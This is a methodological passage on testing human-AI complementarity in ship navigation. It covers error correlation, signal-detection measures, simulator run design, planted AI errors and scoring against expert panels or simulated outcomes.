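*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who treat the AI's advice as more independent of their own information than it is, an error called correlation neglect. As the overlap between the AI's information and the person's grows, the AI has to be stronger to help the person at all, and the strength above which it does better alone falls. The range of AI strength in which the team beats both partners therefore shrinks, and with enough overlap it disappears.

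The officer may also not know how good the AI is. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) compare a person who uses an AI's estimate with the same person working alone, so their results concern augmentation. If the person knows exactly how the AI's estimates relate to the truth and to their own estimates, any information the AI adds can improve the decision, but improvement is much harder to guarantee when the AI's quality is uncertain.

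In their main model, the person and the AI each make a noisy numerical estimate, such as a passing distance. A way of using the AI that is sure never to do worse than ignoring it, and can do better, exists when

γ < δ(1 − r²)

Here γ is the largest plausible covariance between the two partners' errors (how strongly they vary together), δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's estimate and the truth, and r is the correlation between the person's estimate and the truth. γ has to be less than half of δ if r² is 0.5, and less than a tenth of δ if r² is 0.9. An AI is therefore certain to benefit a skilled officer only if its errors have very little in common with the officer's.

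Byun and Wilder compared people and language models on forecasting and social-science benchmarks and found that the errors of the two were positively correlated. Telling the models to focus on factors that others may have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it.

### A proposed cut-off that fails simple checks

In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) derive a critical level of correlation between two partners' errors. They argue that above this level, no method of combining the partners' answers and confidence can beat the better partner. Their model assumes yes-or-no decisions and evidence that follows two bell curves of equal width, one for each true answer. It doesn't cover discussions in which the partners arrive at a new answer.

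At realistic accuracies, the formula for the cut-off gives values above 1, which are impossible for a correlation. When both partners have the same accuracy a, the formula reduces to a²/(1 − a), which is 0.5 at 50% accuracy but 3.2 at 80%. For the officer and AI in the 100-encounter example, the cut-off is 3.12.

Guo and colleagues state that the formula is exact only near chance, and they leave other cases to an extended version. However, they also apply a simpler form of the formula, in which the cut-off roughly equals the partners' accuracy, to partners who are right 80% of the time. In that form the cut-off rises with accuracy, but they write that more accurate partners need a lower correlation.

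Two other formulas fail as well:

- **Best possible team accuracy.** For two partners with unrelated errors who are each right 80% of the time, the formula gives 97.7%. A perfect chooser would get only 96%, and the standard calculation under the same bell-curve assumptions gives 88.3%.
- **Smallest gain.** If neither partner favours one answer over the other, the lower bound for partners who are right 80% and 88% of the time is a gain of 15.6 points. That would put the team above 100%.

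The paper's data still fit the general idea that shared errors limit gains. Among 4,000 human-AI pairs classifying images, those below the estimated cut-off gained an average of 4.2 percentage points over the better partner. Those above it gained an average of 0.3 points, a gain that could be due to chance. But the cut-off is not a sound basis for approving or rejecting a bridge system.

### How well do people combine two judgements?

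Even when a person and an AI rarely make the same errors, the person may not choose well between their own answer and the AI's. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) tested this in three experiments with 113 people. Participants judged whether an image of random dots was mostly blue or mostly orange, 100 times alone and 100 times with an automated aid. They knew the aid was right 93% of the time. In two of the experiments, the aid also showed how strong its evidence was.

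The researchers measured sensitivity, or d′, which is how well someone tells the two kinds of image apart regardless of any preference for one answer. If orange is the signal, a hit is calling an orange image orange and a false alarm is calling a blue one orange. Then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0, and the aid's was 3.

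The researchers used each person's unaided d′ and the aid's d′ to calculate how well seven models of combining the two judgements would perform. The last column combines all three experiments, and a positive number means the model predicted better performance than people achieved.

| Model | How the team decides | Predicted minus observed d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Averages both partners' evidence, with more weight on the more sensitive partner | 1.00 |
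| Uniform weighting | Averages both partners' evidence equally | 0.92 |
| Optimal contingent criterion | The person demands less evidence to agree with the aid than to disagree, by the ideal amount | 0.69 |
| No/no | Answers "no" only if both partners do | 0.46 |
| Best decides | Follows the more sensitive partner every time | 0.29 |
| Probability matching | Follows the aid in 93% of disagreements, chosen at random | 0.11 |
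| Coin flip | Settles each disagreement at random | −0.27 |

People's sensitivity was closest to what the probability-matching model predicted. It was higher than the coin-flip model predicted and lower than the five more efficient models predicted. The hit and false-alarm rates imply that people were right about 84% of the time alone and 90% with the aid, so they would have done better by always following the aid.

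Shared mistakes can't explain this shortfall, because the aid's errors were random and both partners would have been wrong in only about 1% of trials. Someone who always chose the correct partner's answer would have scored about 99%. Nobody can always tell which partner is right, so optimally weighting the two partners' judgments gives a more realistic ceiling. The team's sensitivity (d′) is then the square root of the sum of the partners' squared sensitivities. For a person with a d′ of 2 and an aid with a d′ of 3, that is √(2² + 3²) = 3.6, or about 96% correct.

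People probably weren't using probability matching, even though it predicted their sensitivity well. Bartlett and McCarley also measured how much more readily people answered "orange" when the aid did, and none of the seven models fitted that pattern. They think people more likely adjusted their standard of evidence in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. A model in which each person deferred to the aid at their own fixed rate fitted the data about equally well, but only if those rates were spread evenly from never to always, which the researchers found less plausible.

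Neither showing participants the strength of the aid's evidence nor awarding points for correct answers made a detectable difference. Participants also had practice trials and learned after every trial whether they were right. Such feedback was associated with better results in the reanalysis by Berger and colleagues, but participants here still did not match the aid.

Sorting coloured dots is far simpler than watching traffic from a bridge, and the researchers caution that other tasks and levels of reliability need testing. Still, they suggest probability matching as a rough way to predict a team's performance before building the system. In the 100-encounter example, if the officer followed the AI in 88% of disagreements but couldn't tell when it was wrong, the team would score 87, one below the AI alone.

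## How should the three conditions be run?

All three conditions need the same encounters and the same scoring method. A traffic encounter changes as soon as somebody steers, so a ship experiment needs more preparation than one using pictures of coloured dots, which stay the same whatever anyone answers.

### What has to stay the same

Each encounter should begin with the same ships, courses, speeds and weather in every condition, which in practice requires a simulator. The officer working alone should have everything the bridge would carry without the AI. The AI should get the sensor data it would get at sea, and any fault in those data, such as a wrong AIS position, should also appear on the officer's instruments.

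Small technical compromises in a simulator can put the AI at a disadvantage it might not have on a real ship. In *Navigators' views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation*, Aylward, Weber and colleagues (2022) had 19 Swedish navigators steer through simulated traffic with and without Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring (AIM), a decision aid made by Wärtsilä. AIM received AIS data but no radar data, which the researchers considered acceptable because the simulated sea had no wind or current. But the lack of radar would have put AIM at such a disadvantage if another ship had broadcast a wrong position.

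The combined condition may also give navigators more than advice. AIM let them play the traffic forward on the electronic chart, and they thought this preview did the most for safety. If they had steered better with AIM, the preview might have been the whole reason. An extra condition with the preview but no recommended manoeuvre would separate the effect of the preview from that of the advice.

The clock should start at the same moment in every condition, and officers shouldn't get extra time to read the advice. The AI's settings should also be the same when it works alone as when it advises. AIM makes its suggestions earlier if the user sets a longer warning time, which Aylward and colleagues put at 20 to 24 minutes before the closest point of approach. If the warning time were shorter in one condition, the experiment would in effect compare two different systems.

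A decision aid doesn't steer the ship, so for the AI-alone condition the experimenter has to write a rule that turns its advice into action. *Operationalizing COLREGs in SMART ship navigation* (Weber, Aylward and colleagues, 2022), the project report on the same experiment, describes how AIM gives a main suggestion, sometimes with alternatives, and can change it as the traffic moves. The rule might be to carry out the main suggestion 30 seconds after it appears and to follow any later change. Waiting two minutes could give a different score, so the experimenter should fix the rule before the first run. If an AI only detects ships, it suggests no manoeuvres, so the three conditions can be compared only on detection.

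Vaccaro and colleagues also call for common standards on tasks, incentives and working procedures, so that researchers can compare one experiment with another.

### Runs that diverge after the first order

In the crossing encounter described earlier, the two ships would pass about 520 metres apart after 31 minutes. If the AI turns 30 degrees to starboard after three minutes, and an officer working alone makes the same turn after eleven, the predicted passing distances are 2.3 and 1.7 nautical miles respectively. Twenty minutes into the encounter, the ship's positions in the two runs are about 0.8 miles apart. A third ship that passes well clear in one run may be a danger in the other, so the AI and the officer no longer face the same problem.

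The runs diverge even more if people steer the other ships. Aylward and colleagues put a navigator on each of three ships in the same traffic. This was realistic, because ships at sea respond to each other, but it made the traffic different in every run. One navigator's odd turn could also spoil the encounter for the other two, so three navigators in one run do not give three independent results.

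One remedy is to fork the run, which means saving the simulator's complete state at a chosen moment and starting every condition from a copy. Until then, the autopilot holds the course and the officer only watches, so that the officer takes over knowing what somebody on watch would know. Starting without that knowledge would test a different job, that of a remote operator called to a ship in trouble. A long encounter can have several forks, for example a later one when the other ship has failed to give way, so that everyone can attempt that problem, including officers whose own steering would have avoided it.

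Forking works especially well for supervised autonomy, because the supervised run is the same as the AI-alone run until the supervisor intervenes. The experimenter can fork the run at that moment, let the AI continue alone in the copy, and compare the two outcomes to see whether the intervention helped.

Another remedy is to score only the first decision after the fork, whether that is a turn, a change of speed or holding course. Everybody then answers the same question. The decision needs a deadline, because otherwise an officer who has decided to hold course looks the same as one who hasn't decided yet. Weber and colleagues made a related comparison between each navigator's planned manoeuvre and AIM's suggestion, although agreement with AIM doesn't make a plan correct. Scoring only first decisions leaves out the follow-up checks that Rule 8 requires, so an officer who turns too little and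 corrects it two minutes later would score as a failure.

The experimenter can score whole runs and average over many of them, varying the traffic slightly so that one lucky turn by another ship doesn't decide the result. The AI can repeat an encounter hundreds of times overnight, but officers would remember it, so their average has to come from different officers who each steer it once. The other ships need to follow the same rules of behaviour in every condition. Runs are easy to compare if these ships hold their course whatever happens, but they become unrealistic when ships get close. If the other ships react, the result also depends on their reactions.

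An experimenter can combine these remedies by forking each run, recording the first decision and then letting the run continue to the end. If the team makes better first decisions than the AI but doesn't finish with safer passes, the problem probably lies in what the officers did afterwards.

### The same officers or different ones

In a within-person design, every officer steers both with and without the AI. Each officer is compared with themselves, so differences in skill largely cancel out. In a between-person design, one group has the AI and another doesn't. If the better officers happen to be in one group, their skill can look like an effect of the AI, so this design usually needs more people.

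In the within-person design, the first half of the session affects the second. Officers get used to the simulator, grow tired, or pick up habits from the AI and keep them when it is off. Counterbalancing, in which half the officers start with the AI and half without it, spreads practice and tiredness evenly over both conditions, but it doesn't fully remove the effect of habits learned from the AI. Officers who start with the AI may do better in their later unaided runs, which would make the AI's benefit look too small. As a check, the experimenter can compare the two groups on their first halves alone, which is a small between-person test.

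No officer should meet the same encounter both with and without the AI. Aylward and colleagues followed this rule and randomised the order, but late cancellations left them with 30 unaided and 33 aided trials. The scenario set near the Danish island of Anholt made up 40% of the unaided trials and 27% of the aided ones. If it was the hardest of their three scenarios, a simple average would have made AIM look more helpful than it was. The imbalance did little harm because their article is based mainly on interviews, but an experiment that compares scores should first compare runs within each scenario. Their study also lacked the third condition, in which the AI works alone.

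### Advice before or after the officer's own judgement

The AI's advice can appear as soon as it is ready, or only after the officer has made a judgement. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes the judgement-first version as three stages: an initial human prediction, the AI's advice and a final decision. This version is far more common in research on reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and found that 20 used it and 4 gave advice at once (some used both).

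Its advantage is that it records how each decision changed, so researchers can count the eight outcomes directly. If the officer plans to hold course but turns after the AI recommends it, the advice probably caused the change. When the officer's first judgement already matches the advice, however, researchers cannot tell whether the officer relied on the AI, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out.

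When officers see the AI's advice immediately, there is no unaided first judgement to compare with their final decision. If the AI wrongly recommends holding course and an officer does so, the officer might have held course without the advice. The experimenter therefore has to compare groups, which gives an estimate of how many officers the advice misled but doesn't identify them. Suppose 10 of 12 aided officers hold course in that encounter, but only 4 of 12 unaided officers do. The wrong advice then probably misled about six of the aided officers.

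Asking people for a judgement before they see the AI's results also changes what they do. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results immediately, and eight saw them after making a provisional diagnosis. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%. The second group revised only 5% of the provisional answers that conflicted with the AI's.

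This resistance made the radiologists more accurate when the AI was wrong but less accurate when it was right. On the findings where experts were expected to agree most, those who judged first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for those who saw its results immediately. When the AI was right, those who judged first scored 94% and the others 96%. Across all findings, the AI alone scored 94%, the radiologists who saw its results immediately 91%, and those who judged first 90%. The study was too small to establish whether the one-point gap between the two groups was real.

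In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), Berger, Analytis and colleagues found the same reluctance across ten datasets from medicine, misinformation and other fields. When people's own judgement conflicted with the AI's, they adopted correct advice in only 34% of cases and rejected wrong advice in 80%.

The order may also have affected the maritime survey in which seafarers mostly said an assistant had not changed their plans. Jirak, Maes and colleagues (2025), in *From Sea to System*, designed the survey so that respondents proposed their own action, as a baseline, before seeing the assistant's decision. But respondents had little reason to change their plans, because *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* reports that their own answers generally matched the expected ones already.

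A first answer of this kind is a weak substitute for the human-alone condition, because the officer looks at the traffic again before giving the final answer and may improve as a result. Separate unaided runs with the same total time avoid this problem. Stopping for a first answer is also awkward in a moving encounter. If the simulator keeps running, a ship at 12 knots covers about 370 metres for every minute the officer spends on the question, and if it freezes, the officer gets thinking time that would not be available on a real bridge.

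The main test should show participants the AI's advice at the point planned for the real bridge, which will often be immediately. A smaller test in which participants make their own judgement before seeing the advice can help explain the result.

An experimenter can also combine human and AI judgments without showing anyone the AI's advice. In the "hybrid confirmation tree" proposed by Berger, Analytis and colleagues, a person and the AI judge separately, and a second person decides when the two disagree. This beat ordinary advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. The researchers calculated the result from the AI's answers and those of people working without it, so they needed no new trials. An experimenter could do the same with officers' first decisions. The second person would have to decide 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, and the fair human-alone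 baseline would be two officers.

### Scripted AI

Some experiments use no AI. The researchers write the advice in advance, or a hidden person produces it, and the participants think it comes from software. Researchers call this a Wizard of Oz experiment. Seven of the 22 studies reviewed by Raees and Papangelis simulated their AI in some way.

Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset (2023), in *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships*, used a mock-up system on a simulated bridge. An experienced navigator chose a manoeuvre for each of eight encounters, and the autopilot followed it unless the participant intervened. Four of the manoeuvres were deliberately worse than they could have been, though none would have caused a collision. The seven participants didn't know the system was a mock-up.

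Scripting the advice lets researchers try out a display before the software exists and choose exactly where the advice is wrong, but it cannot supply a true AI-alone baseline. If the researchers had run their eight encounters with nobody on the bridge, the "AI" would have chosen well in four because they had scripted it that way, so a shipowner could not use that 50% to judge any product.

A script also contains only mistakes that a person thought of. Real software may fail in stranger ways, or in the same encounters that officers find hard, which would leave the team less to gain. And a fixed route cannot adapt when another ship does something unexpected.

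A scripted experiment can still establish whether officers do better with that advice than without it, and how often they accept it when it is right and when it is wrong. Researchers can get closer to a full test by recording a real system's output on a large, representative set of encounters and replaying a selection to officers, including some of the system's own mistakes. The full set then provides the AI-alone score. This works best for first decisions, because the recorded advice no longer fits the traffic once the officer has steered differently.

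### A sample design

Suppose an experimenter has 24 officers and 12 encounters. Each officer handles every encounter once, six with the AI and six without it. The experimenter splits the encounters into two sets of six, A and B, of similar difficulty, and splits the officers into four groups of six.

| Officers | First half | Second half | Aided runs | Unaided runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Set A with the AI | Set B alone | 36 | 36 |
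| 7–12 | Set B alone | Set A with the AI | 36 | 36 |
| 13–18 | Set B with the AI | Set A alone | 36 | 36 |
| 19–24 | Set A alone | Set B with the AI | 36 | 36 |
| Total | | | 144 | 144 |

Twelve officers steer each encounter with the AI and twelve steer it alone. Half the officers start with the AI, and each set of encounters comes first equally often. The experimenter randomises the order of encounters within each set and gives everyone practice with the AI beforehand.

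The AI then runs each encounter alone, perhaps 100 times, for 1,200 runs in total. If the software and simulator always behave identically, all 100 runs of an encounter will give the same result, so the runs should include the same small variations in traffic and sensor noise that the officers get. Each encounter should count for one twelfth of the score in every condition. The extra AI runs give a more precise result for these 12 encounters, but they don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from testing only 12.

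Twelve scenarios of about 25 minutes each, the length Aylward and colleagues used, would take about five hours. Forking each run shortly before the first decision and stopping it after ten minutes would cut the total to two hours.

If the AI's advice is wrong in three of the encounters, the design yields 36 trials with wrong advice and 108 with correct advice. Three doesn't divide evenly between the sets, so some officers would get wrong advice twice and others once. Using two or four wrong-advice encounters would avoid that. Half of the 24 officers steer each of these encounters alone, so the experimenter can check whether they are harder than the rest even without the AI.

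### How planted errors can decide the verdict

Researchers often make an AI's advice less accurate than a real system's would be. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice from an AI. They fixed its accuracy at 75%, whether or not its separate assessments of the photos and the specifications agreed. This let them show that people followed the advice more when they could see the assessments agree, even though agreement didn't make the advice more likely to be right. An accuracy of 75% was reasonable for that purpose, but in a test of complementarity it sets the score that the team has to beat.

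Suppose officers alone are right in 85% of encounters. With the AI, they are right in 95% of encounters where its advice is correct and 60% where it is wrong. If w is the share of wrong advice, then

AI alone = 1 − w

Team = 0.95(1 − w) + 0.60w = 0.95 − 0.35w

| Share of wrong advice | Officers alone | AI alone | Team | Team's gain over the better partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 85% | 98% | 94.3% | −3.7 points |
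| 7.7% | 85% | 92.3% | 92.3% | 0 |
| 15% | 85% | 85% | 89.75% | 4.75 points |
| 25% | 85% | 75% | 86.25% | 1.25 points |
| 28.6% | 85% | 71.4% | 85% | 0 |

If 25% of the AI's advice were wrong, the experimenter would report complementarity, but if only 2% were wrong, the same officers behaving in the same way would do worse than the AI alone. In 1,000 encounters, they would correct 12 of the AI's 20 wrong answers but spoil 49 (5%) of its 980 correct ones.

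The team ties with the AI when 0.95 − 0.35w = 1 − w, so 0.65w = 0.05 and w is about 7.7%. It ties with the officers alone when 0.95 − 0.35w = 0.85, so w is about 28.6%. Only between those two values does the team beat both. In general, if the team is right in a share a of encounters with correct advice and a share b of those with wrong advice, it breaks even with the AI at

w = (1 − a) / (1 − a + b)

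These rates are realistic. For the findings with the most expected agreement, Fogliato and colleagues obtained 96% and 62% with immediate advice, which gives a break-even of about 6%. With judgement first, they obtained 94% and 66%, which gives a break-even of about 8%.

The calculation assumes that officers behave the same way however often the AI is wrong, which is doubtful. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) predicted, before testing, that people would use an AI less after seeing more errors, and that errors on easy tasks would reduce use more than errors on hard ones. Officers who get bad advice in a quarter of encounters may check everything. At sea, with a system that is wrong 2% of the time, they might follow it more closely and be right in 99% of encounters with correct advice but only 30% of those with wrong advice. The team would then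 score 97.6%, much closer to the AI's 98% but still below it.

The 85% for officers alone may also change. If a real AI tends to fail in encounters that are also hard for people, a test with many AI errors will contain many hard encounters, and the officers' score will drop. The experimenter should therefore calculate all three scores for the same mix of encounters.

It is better to plant enough errors to measure performance on correct and wrong advice separately, because without planted errors, a 2% error rate would give only about three runs with wrong advice among the 144 aided runs. The experimenter can then calculate the team's score at the error rate the AI shows in a large, representative set of runs. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) shows that performance on correct and wrong advice can differ. On 122 items where the AI had low confidence, showing people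 its two leading answers clearly raised their accuracy when the AI was right but gave no meaningful gain when it was wrong. To find out whether the error rate itself changes behaviour, the experimenter can give one group of officers frequent wrong advice and another very little, then compare how both respond to the same wrong-advice encounter at the end.

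## What should be scored, and against what correct answer?

The calculations so far assume that right decisions can be told from wrong ones. At sea this is often hard because an encounter may have several acceptable solutions. In the crossing encounter described earlier, a 30-degree turn to starboard after eleven minutes gives a closest point of approach of about 1.7 nautical miles. Slowing to 6 knots at the same moment gives about 2.1 nautical miles, ignoring the time the ship needs to lose speed. If the answer key lists only the turn, an officer who slows down gets no credit for a safe decision.

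### Expert panels

An experimenter can ask several experienced navigators to judge each encounter independently. They shouldn't know whether an officer, the AI or a team chose the manoeuvre. They also shouldn't see how the run ended, because a poor manoeuvre can look sensible if another ship happened to turn away. It helps to ask them which manoeuvres are acceptable rather than which is best, since two experts may prefer different manoeuvres and still accept each other's.

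The percentage of encounters on which experts agree can make a panel look more reliable than it is. If two experts each call for action in half the encounters, they will agree on about half by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two agree on 80 of 100 encounters, κ is (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.6.

Dropping encounters on which experts disagree biases the test toward clear cases. Suppose a panel agrees on 70 of 100 encounters, and long simulations later show which decisions in all 100 were safe. In the 70 agreed encounters, the AI alone resolves 66 safely and the team 68. In the 30 disputed ones, the AI resolves 25 and the team 21. If officers alone did worse than both, an experimenter who drops the disputed encounters will report complementarity, although the AI leads by 91 to 89 over the full set. With other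 numbers, the bias could hide a real gain. It is safer to keep the disputed encounters, accept any manoeuvre that most of the panel accepts, and report results for the agreed and disputed encounters separately.

If only one expert sets the correct answers, a study cannot measure how much experts disagree. In the survey reported in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, one captain supplied both the scenarios and the correct answers. This matters little for the clear encounter, but the second encounter was meant to be ambiguous, and another captain might have read it differently.

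Even a large panel may favour the officers, because its members learned the same habits. The panel may reject a safe manoeuvre by the AI because no navigator would have tried it.

### Simulated outcomes

The experimenter can let the simulator continue after the decision and check whether the ships pass safely, instead of asking experts. This also works for the AI-alone condition, which may involve more runs than a panel could watch. *Safety and COLREG evaluation for marine collision avoidance algorithms* (2023) says that testing needs automatic evaluation because of the large number of simulations.

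One run per decision isn't enough, because a bad decision can end well. Suppose two ships meet head-on and the officer turns to port. If the other ship holds its course, they pass clear. If it turns to starboard, as Rule 14 requires, the ships turn into each other's path. The remedy is again to vary the other ship's behaviour across runs and score each decision by the share of runs that end safely.

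The experimenter must also decide what passing distance counts as unsafe. Weber, Sanchez-Heres and Sjöblom (2023) point out in *COLREG 2* that the parameters controlling how software avoids close-quarters situations may differ between algorithms and settings. If an AI aims to pass at 1 mile and the experimenter counts anything less as unsafe, the AI will nearly always succeed, while an officer who passes at 0.8 miles will always fail. With a limit of 0.5 miles, both would succeed. The experimenter should not take the limit from the AI's settings, and should check whether the conclusion holds with a different limit.

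### When people and the planner weigh things differently

*Experimental Validation of a Multi-objective Planning Decision Support System for Ship Routing* (Macesker, Pattipati and colleagues, 2023) shows why it is a problem to score route planning against the route with the lowest cost according to the planning software. In two experiments, people chose among naval routes that the software had calculated. The routes were Pareto-optimal, meaning that none could improve on one objective, such as fuel, without getting worse on another.

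The researchers modelled how people decided from the choices they made. People gave heavy weight to certain features of the context that the planner represented only indirectly, through its costs. For example, a planner might treat a storm as extra fuel and time, while an officer also thinks of the crew working on deck. People's rules of thumb also varied with the scenario.

If the experimenter scores everyone by the planner's costs, the planner gets full marks by definition. The team can at best tie with it, and an officer who avoids the storm loses points. Scoring the routes by what officers prefer gives the officers the advantage. People gave heavy weight to context, but that doesn't prove them right, because they may have counted the same storm twice, once in the planner's costs and again in their own judgement. The people responsible for the voyage should therefore agree on the objectives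 and their weights before anyone chooses a route.

Uziel's thesis, *AI-Augmented Decision Support Systems* (2020), appears to cover the first of the two experiments. Uziel found no practical way to score the routes that the 40 participants chose. Several participants asked for the weather to appear on the map, which suggests that they wanted to judge it for themselves.

### Scoring a whole run

For collision avoidance, the experimenter can calculate several outcome scores from the recorded tracks.

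| Score | How to measure it | Main pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| CPA distance | The smallest distance to any other ship during the run | An average can hide a near-collision |
| Close-quarters situations | The share of runs in which another ship comes closer than a set limit | The result depends on the limit |
| COLREGs compliance | Points for following the rules that apply to the encounter | A ship can follow the rules and still pass too close |
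| Groundings | The share of runs in which the ship enters water too shallow for it | Groundings may be too rare to compare |
| Delay | The extra time needed to reach a fixed point on the original route | Ending the run early hides the cost of returning to the route |
| Fuel | The estimated consumption up to the same point | Small safety margins can save fuel |

Averaging passing distances can hide a dangerous pass. Four passes at 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 0.1 miles average about 1.5 miles, which looks better than four passes at 1.2 miles, even though the 0.1-mile pass was nearly a collision.

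A single limit also ignores direction, although crossing half a mile ahead of a ship is usually riskier than passing half a mile astern. *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning* (2021) describes two refinements. A ship safety domain is a region around the ship that others should not enter, and it usually depends on the type of encounter. A collision risk index mainly combines the distance at the CPA with the time until the CPA, so a predicted pass at 0.3 miles can count as more urgent when it is three minutes away than when it is thirty minutes away.

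COLREGs compliance needs its own score. Woerner et al. evaluate safety and compliance separately, using the rules, experience at sea, court cases and past collisions. The two scores can differ. For example, the ships at Dover that agreed by radio to pass on the unusual side would lose compliance points under Rule 14 even if they passed well clear. Evaluators can adjust the method to local requirements, so they need to use the same settings in all three conditions. The experimenter also has to choose numbers for words such as "early" and "substantial". Porathe, in *Safety of autonomous shipping*, asks whether the rules themselves should include them.

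Delay and fuel are best scored separately from safety. A 30-degree turn held for ten minutes at 12 knots, followed by a return to the route at the same angle, adds about half a mile and less than three minutes. If the experimenter averages delay, fuel and safety into one score, the savings from skipping many such turns could offset a collision. It is better to compare delay and fuel only between conditions that are about equally safe.

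The experimenter should also name the main score before the first run. With six unrelated scores and no real difference between the conditions, there is a 26% chance that at least one will look statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

### Sensitivity, specificity and d′

Some tasks come down to a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to intervene or whether a track is suspicious. The operator can then make two kinds of error, a miss and a false alarm, and an experimenter should count them separately:

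Sensitivity = dangers acted on / all dangers

Specificity = harmless cases left alone / all harmless cases

Sensitivity here means the hit rate, whereas the dot-sorting experiments described earlier used the word for d′. Neither sensitivity nor specificity is enough by itself. For example, a supervisor who intervenes every time has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%.

The measure d′, defined earlier, takes both kinds of error into account. If an officer acts on 90% of dangers and also in 20% of harmless encounters, then

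d′ = z(0.90) − z(0.20) = 1.28 − (−0.84) = 2.12

A more reluctant officer might act on 80% of dangers and in 10% of harmless encounters. That officer's d′ is 0.84 − (−1.28), which is also 2.12. The two officers are equally good at telling danger from safety, but the first needs less evidence before acting. An AI that only makes officers more cautious could therefore raise their sensitivity from 80% to 90% without helping them recognise danger any better.

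With only six dangers in a session, an officer may act on all of them, which makes the hit rate 1 and d′ infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of dangers, which gives a hit rate of 6.5/7, or 0.93. The experimenter corrects the false-alarm rate in the same way.

### When a missed danger costs more

Accuracy counts every error equally, but a missed danger may end in a collision, while a needless intervention may waste only a few minutes. In the hypothetical results below, 50 of 1,000 encounters are dangerous. In the cost column, each missed danger counts as 20 needless interventions.

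| Condition | Missed dangers | Needless interventions | Accuracy | d′ | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers alone | 8 | 100 | 89.2% | 2.2 | 260 |
| AI alone | 5 | 95 | 90.0% | 2.6 | 195 |
| Team | 10 | 30 | 96.0% | 2.7 | 230 |

The team shows complementarity on accuracy and on d′. When a missed danger counts as much as 20 needless interventions, the team still beats the officers but loses to the AI, because it misses twice as many dangers as the AI does. The AI and the team tie at a weight of 13, since 5 × 13 + 95 and 10 × 13 + 30 both equal 160. Above a weight of 35, the team also does worse than the officers. Reporting these break-even points is more useful than defending a weight of 20, since a ferry company and a navy may choose different weights.

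The team's higher d′ suggests that it could do better than the AI by intervening on less evidence. If it caught 90% of dangers, as the AI does, the bell-curve model behind d′ predicts about 74 needless interventions, and the team's cost would fall to 174, below the AI's. The officers may therefore need a different instruction about when to step in rather than a better display.

The result also depends on how common dangerous encounters are. If only 10 of 1,000 encounters were dangerous and the error rates stayed the same, the team's penalty would be about 71 and the AI's 119. So if half the test encounters are dangerous, the experimenter has to recalculate the scores for the mix expected at sea, as with planted errors.

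### Workload, attention and trust

Outcome scores don't measure how hard the officer had to work. An officer may pass every ship safely but have no attention left for an engine alarm. Researchers therefore add process measures, which describe what the officer noticed, did or felt during the task.

| Measure | How researchers take it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Situation-awareness probes | They freeze the simulator without warning, blank the screens and ask where the other ships are, who must give way and what will happen next | Whether the officer then chooses a safe manoeuvre |
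| NASA-TLX workload | After the run, the officer rates mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration | Whether the work was easy because of good support or because the officer stopped checking |
| Response time | They time the interval from the first sign of danger to the officer's first order | Whether the order was right |
| Gaze | An eye tracker records where the officer looks and for how long | Whether the officer understood what was there |
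| Trust scale | The officer rates statements about how reliable or deceptive the system seems | Whether the system deserves the trust |

The best-known probe method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The review by Zhang and colleagues lists a simulator experiment that combined SAGAT with trust surveys.

These measures can help explain a result, but they can't establish complementarity. Except for response time, they can't be meaningfully scored for the AI alone, since software doesn't feel workload or trust itself. At most, they can be used to compare officers with and without the AI, and even then a better rating doesn't necessarily mean a better decision.

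Uziel's experiment compared three displays for choosing routes but didn't score the routes people chose. Each participant made 60 choices with one of the displays. The first had a map and a table, the second added a graph of the probable fuel use or bad weather on each route, and the third also plotted fuel against distance. People with the third display took about 50% longer per choice than those with the second, who also had the smallest pupils of the three groups, a sign of lower mental effort. Uziel concluded that the second display worked best. But a participant who always picked the first route on the list would also have done well on time and effort. Average confidence was similar for all three displays, between 5.8 and 6.0 out of 7.

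The pupil result is also less certain than it looks. The analysis treated more than 103,000 readings as independent, although they came from at most 40 people. A different group used each display, so differences in screen brightness or in people's natural pupil size could account for some of the gaps, which were only 0.2 to 0.4 millimetres.

Trust ratings are hard to interpret if the system never gives bad advice. In the survey that used one captain's answers as the key, 66 of the 166 people who opened the questionnaire completed it. Their trust was about the same in both encounters (p = 0.936), but the assistant never gave misleading advice, so people who trust every system equally would have given the same result. A useful trust measure should fall when the system gets worse. Even then, only trials with wrong advice can show whether people stop following it.

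The survey's ratings of the assistant's explanations were harder to interpret. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely answers to a set of questions vary together, was above 0.9 for the trust questions but only about 0.6 for the explanation questions. Further analysis found three factors behind the explanation questions, so averaging all the answers into one score would mix different opinions.

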